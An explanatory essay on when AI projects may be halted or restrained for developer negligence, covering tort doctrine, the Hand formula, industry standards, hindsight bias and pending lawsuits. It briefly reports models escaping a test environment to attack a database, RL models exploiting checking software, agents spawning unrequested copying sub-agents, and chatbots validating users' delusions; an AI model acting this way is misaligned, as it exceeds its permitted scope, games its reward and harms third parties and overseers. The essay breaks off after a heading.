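# Halting or Restraining AI Projects for Negligence about Their Consequences

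## What is negligence about consequences, and what does it mean to halt a project?

Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts have long applied the idea to drivers, surgeons and factory owners, and it applies equally well to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). An AI developer is negligent about consequences when it fails to find out what its system may do, or finds out and does not act on it. Halting a project means stopping the work, or one stage of it, with or without a plan to resume.

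Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The United States regulates these companies lightly. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them under existing law. (Tort law lets injured people sue those who injured them.) Negligence is therefore the natural place to begin, although the word means different things in civil and criminal law.

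### Negligence and its neighbours

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, describes a negligent person as one who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a page from an open legal casebook, reproduces the rule and its main factors: the likelihood of harm, its potential severity, and the burden of taking precautions. The duty protects strangers as well as customers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

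*Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* (Simons, 2002) treats as central the point that negligence depends on what someone could reasonably foresee when they acted, not on hindsight. A developer can therefore be negligent even if, by luck, nobody is hurt, and can do terrible damage without being negligent. The paper also describes a sliding scale in which likelier and graver harms require a stronger justification for risking them. Almost any reason would justify the risk from a spelling checker with a few bugs, but very few would justify the risk from a model that might help someone shut down a power grid.

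An example from van der Merwe and colleagues helps to distinguish negligence from more serious kinds of fault and from accident. Researchers at an AI company, wanting to know what their model can do, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes drafted by the American Law Institute, the same damage can involve different kinds of fault, depending on what the people in charge had in mind. If they wanted the worm to escape, they acted purposely. If they did not want it to escape but were aware that it was practically certain to, they acted knowingly. If an engineer had reported the hole and management ran the test anyway, management acted recklessly, which the code defines as when a person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk".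 If nobody knew about the hole because nobody had looked, though any competent team would have, they were negligent. If the team had looked, using the best methods of the day, and the worm found a flaw that no competent developer could have expected, the escape was an accident and nobody was at fault.

A company's good intentions are no defense to a charge of negligence, because negligence does not require intent to harm. Wisconsin's standard jury instruction, quoted in an opinion in *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*, describes the negligent person as acting "without intending to do harm".

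Negligence is harder to distinguish from recklessness, because criminal and civil lawyers draw the line differently. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a reckless person is aware of the risk and a negligent person is not, and both must depart grossly from the proper standard. Civil negligence is wider because an ordinary lapse is enough, and Simons points out that it covers both people who unreasonably failed to notice a risk and people who noticed it and unreasonably ran it. So the managers who ignored Monday's warning also failed to take reasonable care, and the worm's victims could win a civil case without proving that the managers ever received the warning. The civil sense suits AI developers better, since outsiders can rarely tell what a company's managers knew. Recklessness remains the term for the more serious case, where the developer knew of the risk and ignored it.

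### Not asking, judging badly, and not acting

Simons distinguishes inadvertence, mistake, and an unreasonable decision to run a known risk as forms of negligence. A driver is inadvertent if he changes lanes without thinking about the blind spot, mistaken if he notices pedestrians ahead but overestimates his driving skill, and unreasonable if he understands the danger but takes the risk because he is in a hurry. AI developers can fail in the same ways.

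A company that releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it has failed to inquire into the consequences. Whether someone has to inquire depends on what they are about to do. Simons gives the example of a passenger who pays no attention to a car's brakes. The passenger does nothing wrong, since he has no reason to expect to drive, but the driver must attend to them. A model's developer is clearly in the driver's position. Researching hazards is itself one of the precautions a manufacturer should take. Simons observes that if Ford negligently failed to realise that the Pinto's fuel tank was in a dangerous place, the cause may have been too little of this research beforehand.

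A developer can also consider the consequences of its model and get them badly wrong. Ramakrishnan reports that a little further training, or some extra software around a model, often makes it much better at a task. A company that tests only the bare model, sees a poor score and declares the model harmless has therefore misjudged it. Such an error isn't always negligent, because the most effective ways of drawing out a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, in which case anybody would have made the same mistake.

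The remaining failure is knowing about a danger and not acting on it. For example, a test produces an alarming result, but management keeps the launch date, perhaps because it cares too much about being first or too little about harm to people it will never meet.

A company that knew of a risk and did nothing will usually have emails and test reports that show it, while a company that never asked will have no such records. Ramakrishnan argues that tort liability makes this worse, because the prospect of a lawsuit discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly counters that incentive. In a passage from *Global-Tech* reproduced in the Vermont Legislature's *Willful Blindness* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated anyone who takes "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing" as more culpable than someone who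 is reckless or negligent. A manager who cancels a test because he is fairly sure what it would show might fit that description, but one who never thought of the test would not. Since never thinking of a test leaves the least evidence and is also the least culpable failure in law, there is good reason to examine what a developer did not test as closely as what it found.

### The stages of a project

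An AI model consists of a vast number of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers do not write the weights by hand. Ramakrishnan describes how developers arrive at them and what they do with the resulting model. Halting a project means stopping something different at each stage.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and sets the model's weights roughly at random. A program then gives the model part of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This repeats until the predictions are reliably good. It takes a huge amount of computing power, which developers mostly get from a few cloud companies. Stopping at this stage leaves those machines idle and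 means the finished model never exists. It also means deciding with the least evidence, because nobody can yet test what the finished model could do.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Many of the tasks are in coding or mathematics, where software can check the answer, and Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent gains in those fields. A known hazard is that the model may learn to exploit flaws in the checking software. A developer can suspend RL altogether or drop only the tasks that teach a dangerous skill, and it keeps the pretrained model either way.

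Testing measures what a model can do and how often it behaves badly. A test of hacking ability can itself do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked another company's database. In such a case, it makes sense to halt only that test until the environment is secure, because halting all testing would leave everyone more ignorant about the model.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Its main purpose is to speed up AI research, which many developers hope eventually to automate entirely. Although customers don't see this use, a model with access to the company's computers can still cause harm. The developer can cut off internal users' access to the model, or let them keep using it but disconnect it from the internet.

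Most frontier developers offer a model through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights private, which lets them watch for misuse, suspend a customer, fix a fault or switch the model off. Others post the weights online for anyone to download, which is known as open release. Anyone with modest technical skill can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Because the developer cannot recall the copies, a halt is useful only before the upload.

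In practice the stages overlap. A company may be selling one model while testing its replacement and pretraining the one after that, so an instruction to "stop the project" is incomplete without the stage and the model.

### From monitoring to deletion

A pause is a halt that is meant to end, either on a set date or once the developer has met set conditions. Restraint is any limit short of a halt. The main measures are listed below, roughly from mildest to strongest.

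1. Added monitoring. Work continues, but people or software look more closely at what the model does and at what users ask of it.
2. Restricted access. Only some people may use the model or its riskier abilities, for example after proving their age or profession. A developer may let the operators of critical infrastructure in early so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.
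3. Delayed release. The model exists and the company may be using it, but the public has to wait. Anthropic delayed a release in 2026 because the model was so capable at cyberattack.
4. Suspended training. The developer stops pretraining, RL or both, so that the model gets no more capable in the meantime.
5. Withdrawal. The developer takes a model away from people who already have it. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 93* sets out, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.
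6. Deletion of the model. The developer destroys the weights. If it later changes its mind, it must train the model again.

Monitoring, restricted access and delayed release are restraints. Suspending all training halts that stage of the project, while suspending only one kind of training is a restraint. Withdrawing a model halts its release, though research on it may continue. Deleting a model ends work on it, but achieves very little if thieves have taken the weights or the developer has posted them online.

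The order is only rough, since withdrawing a product that millions of people rely on may well be more disruptive than suspending training for a fortnight. Some of these measures also need advance planning if they are to be used quickly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of measures for models already in use, treats emergency shutdown as a separate problem, and gives a framework covering preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It lists the harm that a correction may do to the company itself as one of the disincentives.

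### Fault and danger

Whether a developer has behaved badly is a separate question from whether its project threatens anyone. Four invented cases show how the answers can differ.

Suppose first that a company trains a model to find software flaws and tests it on a network without checking whether the model can get out, and it can. The company is careless and the project is dangerous, so the case for stopping the test at once is about as strong as it can be.

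At the other extreme, a company builds a small model to sort invoices, tests it as much as the job warrants, and finds that it sometimes misfiles a bill. The developer is careful and the project is harmless, so halting it would cost money without protecting anyone.

A company can be careless even when its product is harmless. Suppose it releases a general chatbot without testing whether the chatbot could help someone make a dangerous virus, although all its competitors run that test. Outside researchers then run it and find that the chatbot is less helpful for this than a textbook. The company was still at fault because, as Simons notes, a person can be unreasonable in failing to suspect something that turns out not to be true. But tort law normally gives no remedy where there has been no harm, and withdrawing the chatbot would not protect anyone from a virus. A better response is to make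 the company run the tests, open its procedures to an outside check, or pay a penalty. However, nobody could have known that the chatbot was harmless until the researchers had their results, so a short pause for testing may be reasonable at that point even though a longer halt would not be.

The last company is careful. It runs every test that a competent developer would run, brings in outside experts and releases the model with good safeguards. Six months later, someone outside the company discovers an unforeseen way to remove the safeguards, and amateurs can now use the model to attack hospital computers. The company has done nothing wrong, but there is still good reason to restrict or withdraw the model until it has a fix, because such attacks would endanger patients regardless of who is at fault.

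Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even if they took all due care. Courts apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Even if it did qualify, strict liability would only make the company pay for harm, without requiring it to halt the project.

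European law comes closer to a restraint without fault. The European Commission's *Article 79*, a summary of that article of the AI Act, describes how authorities require correction of a risky system that breaks the rules, which may include withdrawal or recall. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that present a risk even though they comply with the Act. Authorities must require corrective measures for these systems too. A company can obey every regulation and still be negligent, but the duty to correct arises from the risk, so no one has to prove that the company did anything wrong.

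One might object that careful projects are often the valuable ones. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a developer captures only some of its model's benefits, and may hold back useful abilities if it has to pay for every harm. A halt can sacrifice the same benefits. For example, the hospitals in the example might have been using the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Such losses don't justify leaving the danger in place, but they seem a good reason to choose the mildest measure that removes it.

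The careful company is blameless at first, but once it hears about the trick, it knows that its model puts patients at risk. If it then changes nothing, without a reason strong enough to justify the risk, it becomes reckless.

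## How can one tell whether a developer took reasonable care?

Somebody has to work out from evidence whether a real developer took reasonable care, usually after something has gone wrong. American courts do this by breaking a negligence claim into elements. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists these as duty, breach, causation and injury. The injured person has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

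### The elements of a claim

The question of duty is whether the developer owed the injured person any care at all. According to Choi, this duty is so broad that defendants seldom dispute it. But AI developers do dispute it. OpenAI faces claims that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. This argument has some merit, since people generally have no duty to stop third parties from committing crimes. But Choi notes an exception for anyone who actively increased the danger, so whether OpenAI had a duty may depend on what ChatGPT told the shooter.

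A developer breaches its duty when it fails to take reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care by what a prudent person in the same line of work would do, whatever the defendant's own abilities. A teenager with a new licence has to drive as well as everybody else. Likewise, Choi writes, an unpaid hobbyist who builds models must know what a prudent model-builder would know, and cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. But developers do not have to adopt research that is not yet well established.

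A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 alleges an unusually clear breach. According to her complaint, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), ChatGPT fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. She says that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut his account, but that an employee read the chats the next day and restored it. When she reported him herself about two months later, OpenAI allegedly called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI may have an explanation for the employee's decision. If the claims are true, OpenAI could hardly say that it did not foresee the danger, and restricting one account would have taken almost no effort.

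To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, which is impossible if the missing safeguard would have failed anyway. The injury must also be foreseeable enough, and close enough to the carelessness, for it to be fair to hold the developer responsible. Courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, so a developer might be responsible even if a criminal tricked the model into misbehaving. Choi thinks the developer has a stronger argument against responsibility if somebody else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently.

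Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that a developer could blame the model itself. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further AI agents that copy vast amounts of copyrighted material, although nobody told them to. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user and developer can each say that they never foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care its makers took. Choi is less worried. He thinks a company that deploys a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible, because it need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. That seems right, since anyone who lets a model act unsupervised can expect it to do some things that nobody asked for.

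The last element is injury. Courts readily accept bodily harm and property damage, but often reject claims for purely financial loss or for distress alone. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A model that blackmailed a stranger would be one example.

Someone deciding whether to halt a project should not wait for an injury, and without an injury there is no causation to prove. That leaves duty and breach to judge, and breach is much harder.

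### What a precaution is worth

The best-known test of breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, that sank in January 1944. Men from a tug adjusted the barge's lines at a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way, the barge drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee had left the evening before and had not come back. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless too.

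Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. In other words, a person must take a precaution when its burden is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

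Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that writes software, and there is a 1% chance that the model will cause $500 million of property damage. For $2 million, the company could install monitoring that cuts the chance to 0.2%. This would reduce the expected harm from $5 million (1% of $500 million) to $1 million. Since the monitoring would save $4 million on average and cost $2 million, leaving it out would be negligent.

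If both probabilities were a tenth as large and everything else stayed the same, monitoring would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.02%, and the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. It would then save only $400,000 on average, so a reasonable company may leave it out.

Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the whole expected harm, which is correct only if the precaution eliminates the risk. If the monitoring in the first version cost $4.5 million, reasonable care would not require it, because it would prevent only $4 million of the $5 million in expected harm.

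The figures must also include everyone's gains and losses. A company that counts only its own losses from a disaster will set L too low, since most of the damage may fall on other people. It may also set B too low if it counts the engineers' wages but not the loss to customers who wait an extra month for a useful model.

### When nobody knows the probability

In the example, changing the probability by a factor of ten reversed the verdict, and AI developers seldom know a probability that precisely. Choi points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges in its AI risk framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

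The formula is still useful, because one can use it to calculate how much a precaution must reduce the probability of a disaster to justify its cost. Monitoring that costs $2 million and might prevent a $500 million disaster pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. The company can then ask whether it has good grounds for thinking that the true reduction is smaller, which is often easier than estimating the probability from scratch. If the possible damage were $500 billion, the break-even reduction would be only four in a million, and the company would have to know the model remarkably well to be sure that the monitoring was not worth having.

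One danger of this reasoning is that anyone can imagine a harm so large that it justifies any precaution, including never building anything. The imagined harm therefore needs some supporting evidence, such as a worrying test result, a similar accident or a plausible account of how the model would cause it. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that warnings from AI experts and the companies' own acknowledgements will tend to make serious forms of misuse foreseeable in court. These warnings and acknowledgements can also help to show which harms are realistic enough to include in the calculation.

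When the harm is moderate and the precaution is expensive, running the formula backwards may not settle whether the developer took reasonable care. If one competent engineer thinks monitoring would reduce the risk by 0.1 points and another thinks 1 point, both could be reasonable. It would be unfair to call the developer negligent merely for siding with the first, but it may still be negligent if it could have cheaply found out which engineer was right.

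### What everyone else does

A developer might say in its defence that none of its competitors takes the precaution either. Judge Hand rejected that argument in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when two of the barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radio sets, so their masters missed a forecast that should have sent them into shelter. Only one of the coastal shipping lines supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the two tugs liable.

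Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a course page with long extracts from the opinion, includes its most famous passage. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He added that neglecting some precautions is inexcusable even if the neglect is universal.

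Hand did not need to go that far. The tugs had no settled custom about radios, since some carried them and some did not, and Hand said it was enough that those who thought the device necessary were right. He also stressed that a good set was cheap and reasonably reliable. The decision therefore strongly supports requiring a developer to run a cheap, proven test that a competitor already runs, but gives much weaker support for requiring an experimental technique that nobody has shown to work.

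*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary standards already carry legal weight. Its main example is NIST's framework. No law requires developers to follow it, but courts judge by reasonable practice, so a victim's lawyer can show it to a jury and ask why the developer ignored it. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise say that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. In *Negligence & AI* (2026), Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that plaintiffs may also present a company's internal policies and public statements as a standard that the company set for itself and failed to meet.

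A vague standard is hard to break, which weakens this argument. NIST's framework lists broad principles such as safety, resilience and fairness, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A developer that ran one weak test could claim to have followed it. A court could more easily tell whether a developer had broken a specific promise, such as to test every new model's hacking ability before release. But that gives a company that expects lawsuits a reason to promise nothing specific. Och does not advise companies to go without policies, but wants their policies to be realistic rather than aspirational.

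Legislation is a firmer basis for judging care. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking certain safety laws is itself proof of unreasonable conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight lawsuits against OpenAI, four of which rely on this doctrine. Obeying the law can persuade a court that a developer was careful, but as Choi says, it is not automatic proof.

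### The duty to find out

The masters of the two tugs did not know that a gale was coming, but Hand held the tugs liable because, with proper radios, the masters would have known. So the case is as much about a duty to find out as about custom. Hand criticised inspections of the barges' pumps as "perfunctory" and said that adequate ones would have prevented the loss, so the case is also about inspecting properly. A developer that runs a safety test no model could fail is in much the same position as the pump inspectors.

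Hand's formula also determines how much testing a developer must do, because a test is itself a precaution. The invented company from earlier might think there is a one in four chance that the risk of disaster is 1% and a three in four chance that it is only 0.1%. Monitoring would save $4 million if the risk is high and $400,000 if it is low, an average of $1.3 million. Since monitoring costs $2 million, the company seems entitled to do without it.

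But suppose a $50,000 test would show which figure is right. One time in four the result would be bad, and the company would then buy the monitoring and prevent $4 million of harm. On average, the test therefore prevents $1 million of harm and costs $550,000, including a one-in-four chance of spending $2 million on monitoring. The company has a duty to run the test, even though it has no duty to buy the monitoring based on what it knows now. Not knowing which figure is right would be a good excuse only if the company could not have found out so cheaply.

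The argument supports testing only if the test is reasonably accurate and the company is willing to act on a bad result.

Organisations can also get into the habit of overlooking risks they would rather not know about. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on the governance of nuclear power in Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Serious safety problems persisted although everyone was following formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues fear the same could happen at AI companies that use their most advanced models internally, where outside regulators cannot see them. They recommend that NIST's framework include specific guidance against this habit, and that developers document which risks they decide to accept and why.

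In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) bases a developer's duty to look for harm on fiduciary law rather than accident law. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over someone else's interests and must act for that person's benefit. Lange argues that a developer becomes a fiduciary when it designs an assistant to encourage people to rely on it for weeks or months, because the developer controls the assistant's memory and personality and users cannot check how the developer uses that control. On this view, the developer's duties include monitoring for harm across its users as a whole, and it can breach them even if no user is harmed.

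Choi mentions a common objection to such proposals, that a company cannot be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once. Lange's argument is also limited to people who use an assistant regularly, so it would not help a hospital patient who has never used the model that someone uses to attack the hospital's computers. For strangers like him, the duty to find out has to rest on ordinary negligence.

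Ordinary negligence law still gives a company that fears lawsuits a reason not to investigate its models, though one of Ramakrishnan's proposed reforms might weaken that incentive a little. Under a malfunction doctrine, which courts already use for defective products, a victim could take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect. A company would then get less protection from having nothing in its files. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change in liability rules would solve the problem, and he wants government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

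### Can anyone define reasonable AI development?

Choi favours negligence law because it directs attention to the people who build AI systems, but he questions whether a court can say what a reasonable developer would have done. Reasonableness works well as a standard where a community broadly agrees about how to behave, and programmers have never had that agreement. Despite long efforts to define reasonable software development, they remain split into rival factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Choi sees some hope for agreement in AI, because there are few commercial developers and they use fairly similar methods.

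In case that hope fails, Choi suggests treating AI developers like doctors, whom courts judge by customary care. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine is not negligent, even if most of the profession thinks the treatment is wrong. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, and he would like someone to compile a list of the worst.

The difficulty with customary care, as Hand saw in 1932, is that a whole industry can be careless. AI developers are under a good deal of pressure to race each other. If every frontier developer skips a useful test for that reason, skipping it becomes the custom, and a court that defers to custom would excuse them all unless the omission was obviously unacceptable.

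Ramakrishnan would keep the ordinary standard, with some reforms. He thinks a general, flexible rule suits AI models better than a specialised one, because the same model may write code, advise patients and negotiate contracts. But he does not think the standard is sufficient, and he urgently calls for regulation that applies before anyone is hurt.

The disagreement matters less for gross failures than for borderline ones. A company that tests a hacking model without checking whether the test network connects to the internet is negligent on either view, especially since models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. But suppose a company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and its critics say it should use 20%. There is no industry custom, no agreed way to measure the benefit, and little reason to expect a jury to find the right answer. Choi's doubts seem justified in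 such cases, and a charge of negligence should rest on something more definite.

Strict liability avoids this question because it holds developers liable whether or not they were careless. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for American states drafted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, partly on the ground that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Developers would have to pay for any catastrophic harm, and could not use the model's autonomy as a defence. Harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, substantially injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations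 in a training run.

In theory, strict liability leads to the same precautions as negligence. If the invented company had to pay for all harm, it would expect to pay $5 million without monitoring and $3 million with it, made up of $1 million in damages and $2 million for the equipment. It would buy the monitoring, and no court would have to estimate probabilities.

The two rules differ in what the careful company pays, which averages $3 million under strict liability and $2 million under negligence. If the project would earn the company $2.5 million before these costs, strict liability makes it unprofitable, even if it would have benefited the public far more. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because of losses like this. Choi also objects that although strict liability encourages whoever knows best how to prevent harm to use that knowledge, it only penalises developers if they do not know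 how to prevent harm at a sensible cost. He concedes that people who think AI is not ready for release may want that.

Negligence would still matter under the bill. The $500 million of property damage in the example is below the bill's threshold, so the victims would still have to prove negligence, and the bill expressly preserves their right to sue for it. Strict liability would not help much in deciding which companies to stop, because a company that pays for a catastrophe under such a law may have been reckless or merely unlucky, and it cannot pay out more than it owns in either case.

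### What courts have decided

Courts have so far settled very little about what AI developers owe people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a chatbot, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the complaint alleged no recognisable legal duty, according to an excerpt from George Mason University. In May 2025 the court let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Commentators disagree about what the court decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) states that the court found the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq describes that question as still open.

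A Georgia trial court considered reasonable care in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Finding OpenAI at fault merely for releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes would have amounted to strict liability. The judge also had other reasons, including ChatGPT's warnings about its own errors, so the case is a modest precedent.

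Most of the other cases are unfinished. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT worsened users' delusions or encouraged suicide. One claim, according to McGuireWoods (2025), is that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about a young man's suicidal thoughts while the chatbot kept giving him validation and guidance. When Mondaq surveyed the field in early 2026, the court in another of the San Francisco cases, *Raine v. OpenAI*, had not yet decided the questions of duty, defect or causation. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related one in state court. His ruling was about procedure. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI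 was still asking for the Florida State University cases to be dismissed.

All these cases are about what a chatbot told someone. A judge deciding whether a company had tested a hacking model carefully enough would, for now, have to rely mostly on older negligence cases about barges and tugs.

### Judging after the disaster

Och notes that courts often decide cases years after the events. By then everybody knows how things turned out. People who know that something happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

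Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight bias affects judgments of negligence. One group took part in a mock administrative hearing and decided whether a city should take a precaution against a river flooding. A second group read parallel evidence as a mock trial, learned that the flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution necessary, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent for omitting it. A third group also judged in hindsight, using a procedure meant to counteract the bias, but it made no significant difference.

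In terms of Hand's formula, the people who knew about the flood put P too high. A jury could make the same mistake about the invented company. If the true risk was 0.1%, the company was entitled to do without monitoring, but after the disaster a jury might easily believe the risk had been 1% and find the company negligent. People can also make the opposite error when a gamble succeeds, and mistake luck for good judgment.

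Records made at the time reduce hindsight bias because they show what the developer knew and expected before anyone could know the outcome. If a dated risk assessment gives a 0.1% chance of disaster and includes the test results behind that figure, a reviewer can judge whether the estimate was sensible on that evidence, instead of making a new estimate knowing that the disaster happened. Och recommends keeping risk assessments, testing protocols and monitoring records partly because they help show what was foreseeable.

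But handing over the file may not be enough, because both groups in the flood experiment read parallel evidence and still disagreed. It would be better to give the file, cut off at the date of the decision, to experts who do not know what happened next, and ask them what they would have done. This is hardly possible after a famous disaster. It is much easier while a project is still under way, because neither the developer nor the person deciding whether to halt it knows the outcome yet.

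A company also writes its own records, perhaps with a future lawsuit in mind. A reassuring risk assessment deserves less trust if it appeared the day before launch, or if engineers were sending alarmed messages that same week.

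## How does inattention to consequences show in AI development?

AI developers rarely admit that they didn't consider what a system might do, so outsiders have to infer it from research papers, published test results, companies' accounts of bad launches and, occasionally, official investigations into deaths. Much of this evidence is only that a developer didn't mention possible consequences, which can have innocent explanations.

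### Harms that nobody mentions

In 2022 Abeba Birhane and five colleagues published a study of the values in machine-learning research. They read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and recorded how the authors justified their work and whether they discussed possible harms. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), 98 of the papers never mentioned a negative impact, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it. By contrast, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a 2021 version of the study in which 87% of the papers valued performance, the most common value.

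These counts are dated, because the papers appeared in 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS asked authors to write about harm. NeurIPS now has a checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, on which authors must state whether their paper discusses both good and bad effects on society. Examples in the guidance include disinformation, surveillance and unfair decisions about particular groups. Authors may answer that the question does not apply if they explain why.

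Researchers can answer a form's question about social effects without thinking about those effects. The 2026 paper compares statistical models that predict how long it will be until some event, such as a patient's death. To justify its answer on social effects, the paper calls the work "a deep benchmark analysis uncovering trends in model selection strategies and dataset regimes". This describes the paper but mentions no effect on anyone. The omission is probably harmless here, but people who write about face recognition could fill in the form the same way.

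*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) looks for values in a much wider range of research and tracks them over time. But few researchers would discuss harm in an abstract, so this kind of study can't settle whether they think about consequences more than they used to. The research team hopes to extend the work to introductions and full papers.

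A paper that never mentions harm does not show that anyone was negligent. Someone who publishes a slightly faster algorithm is rather like Simons's passenger, who has no reason to think about the car's brakes. The number of such papers is better evidence of a professional habit of not discussing harm than of negligence. Companies hire people with that habit, and a company that turns the algorithm into a product is like the driver, who does have reason to think about the brakes.

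### Tests that nobody reports

In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, a model that by its own account came close to the best American ones, and posted the weights online. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in a weekly AI newsletter, pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any safety testing before release. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and how it tested it.)

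The article acknowledges that DeepSeek may have run the tests without publishing the results. The missing report is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek skipped the tests, but much stronger evidence that it gave outsiders no way to check whether it had run them.

According to Transformer, V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. If V3.2 really was only slightly behind their models, DeepSeek had good reason to test for the same ability, especially because it could not take back the weights once it had posted them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had already been released when people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate.

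Anyone considering halting a project like this should first ask for the test results. A company that has them can hand them over in a day, but one that has never run the tests will need time to do so, which a pause before the upload would provide.

### Warnings that lose to good numbers

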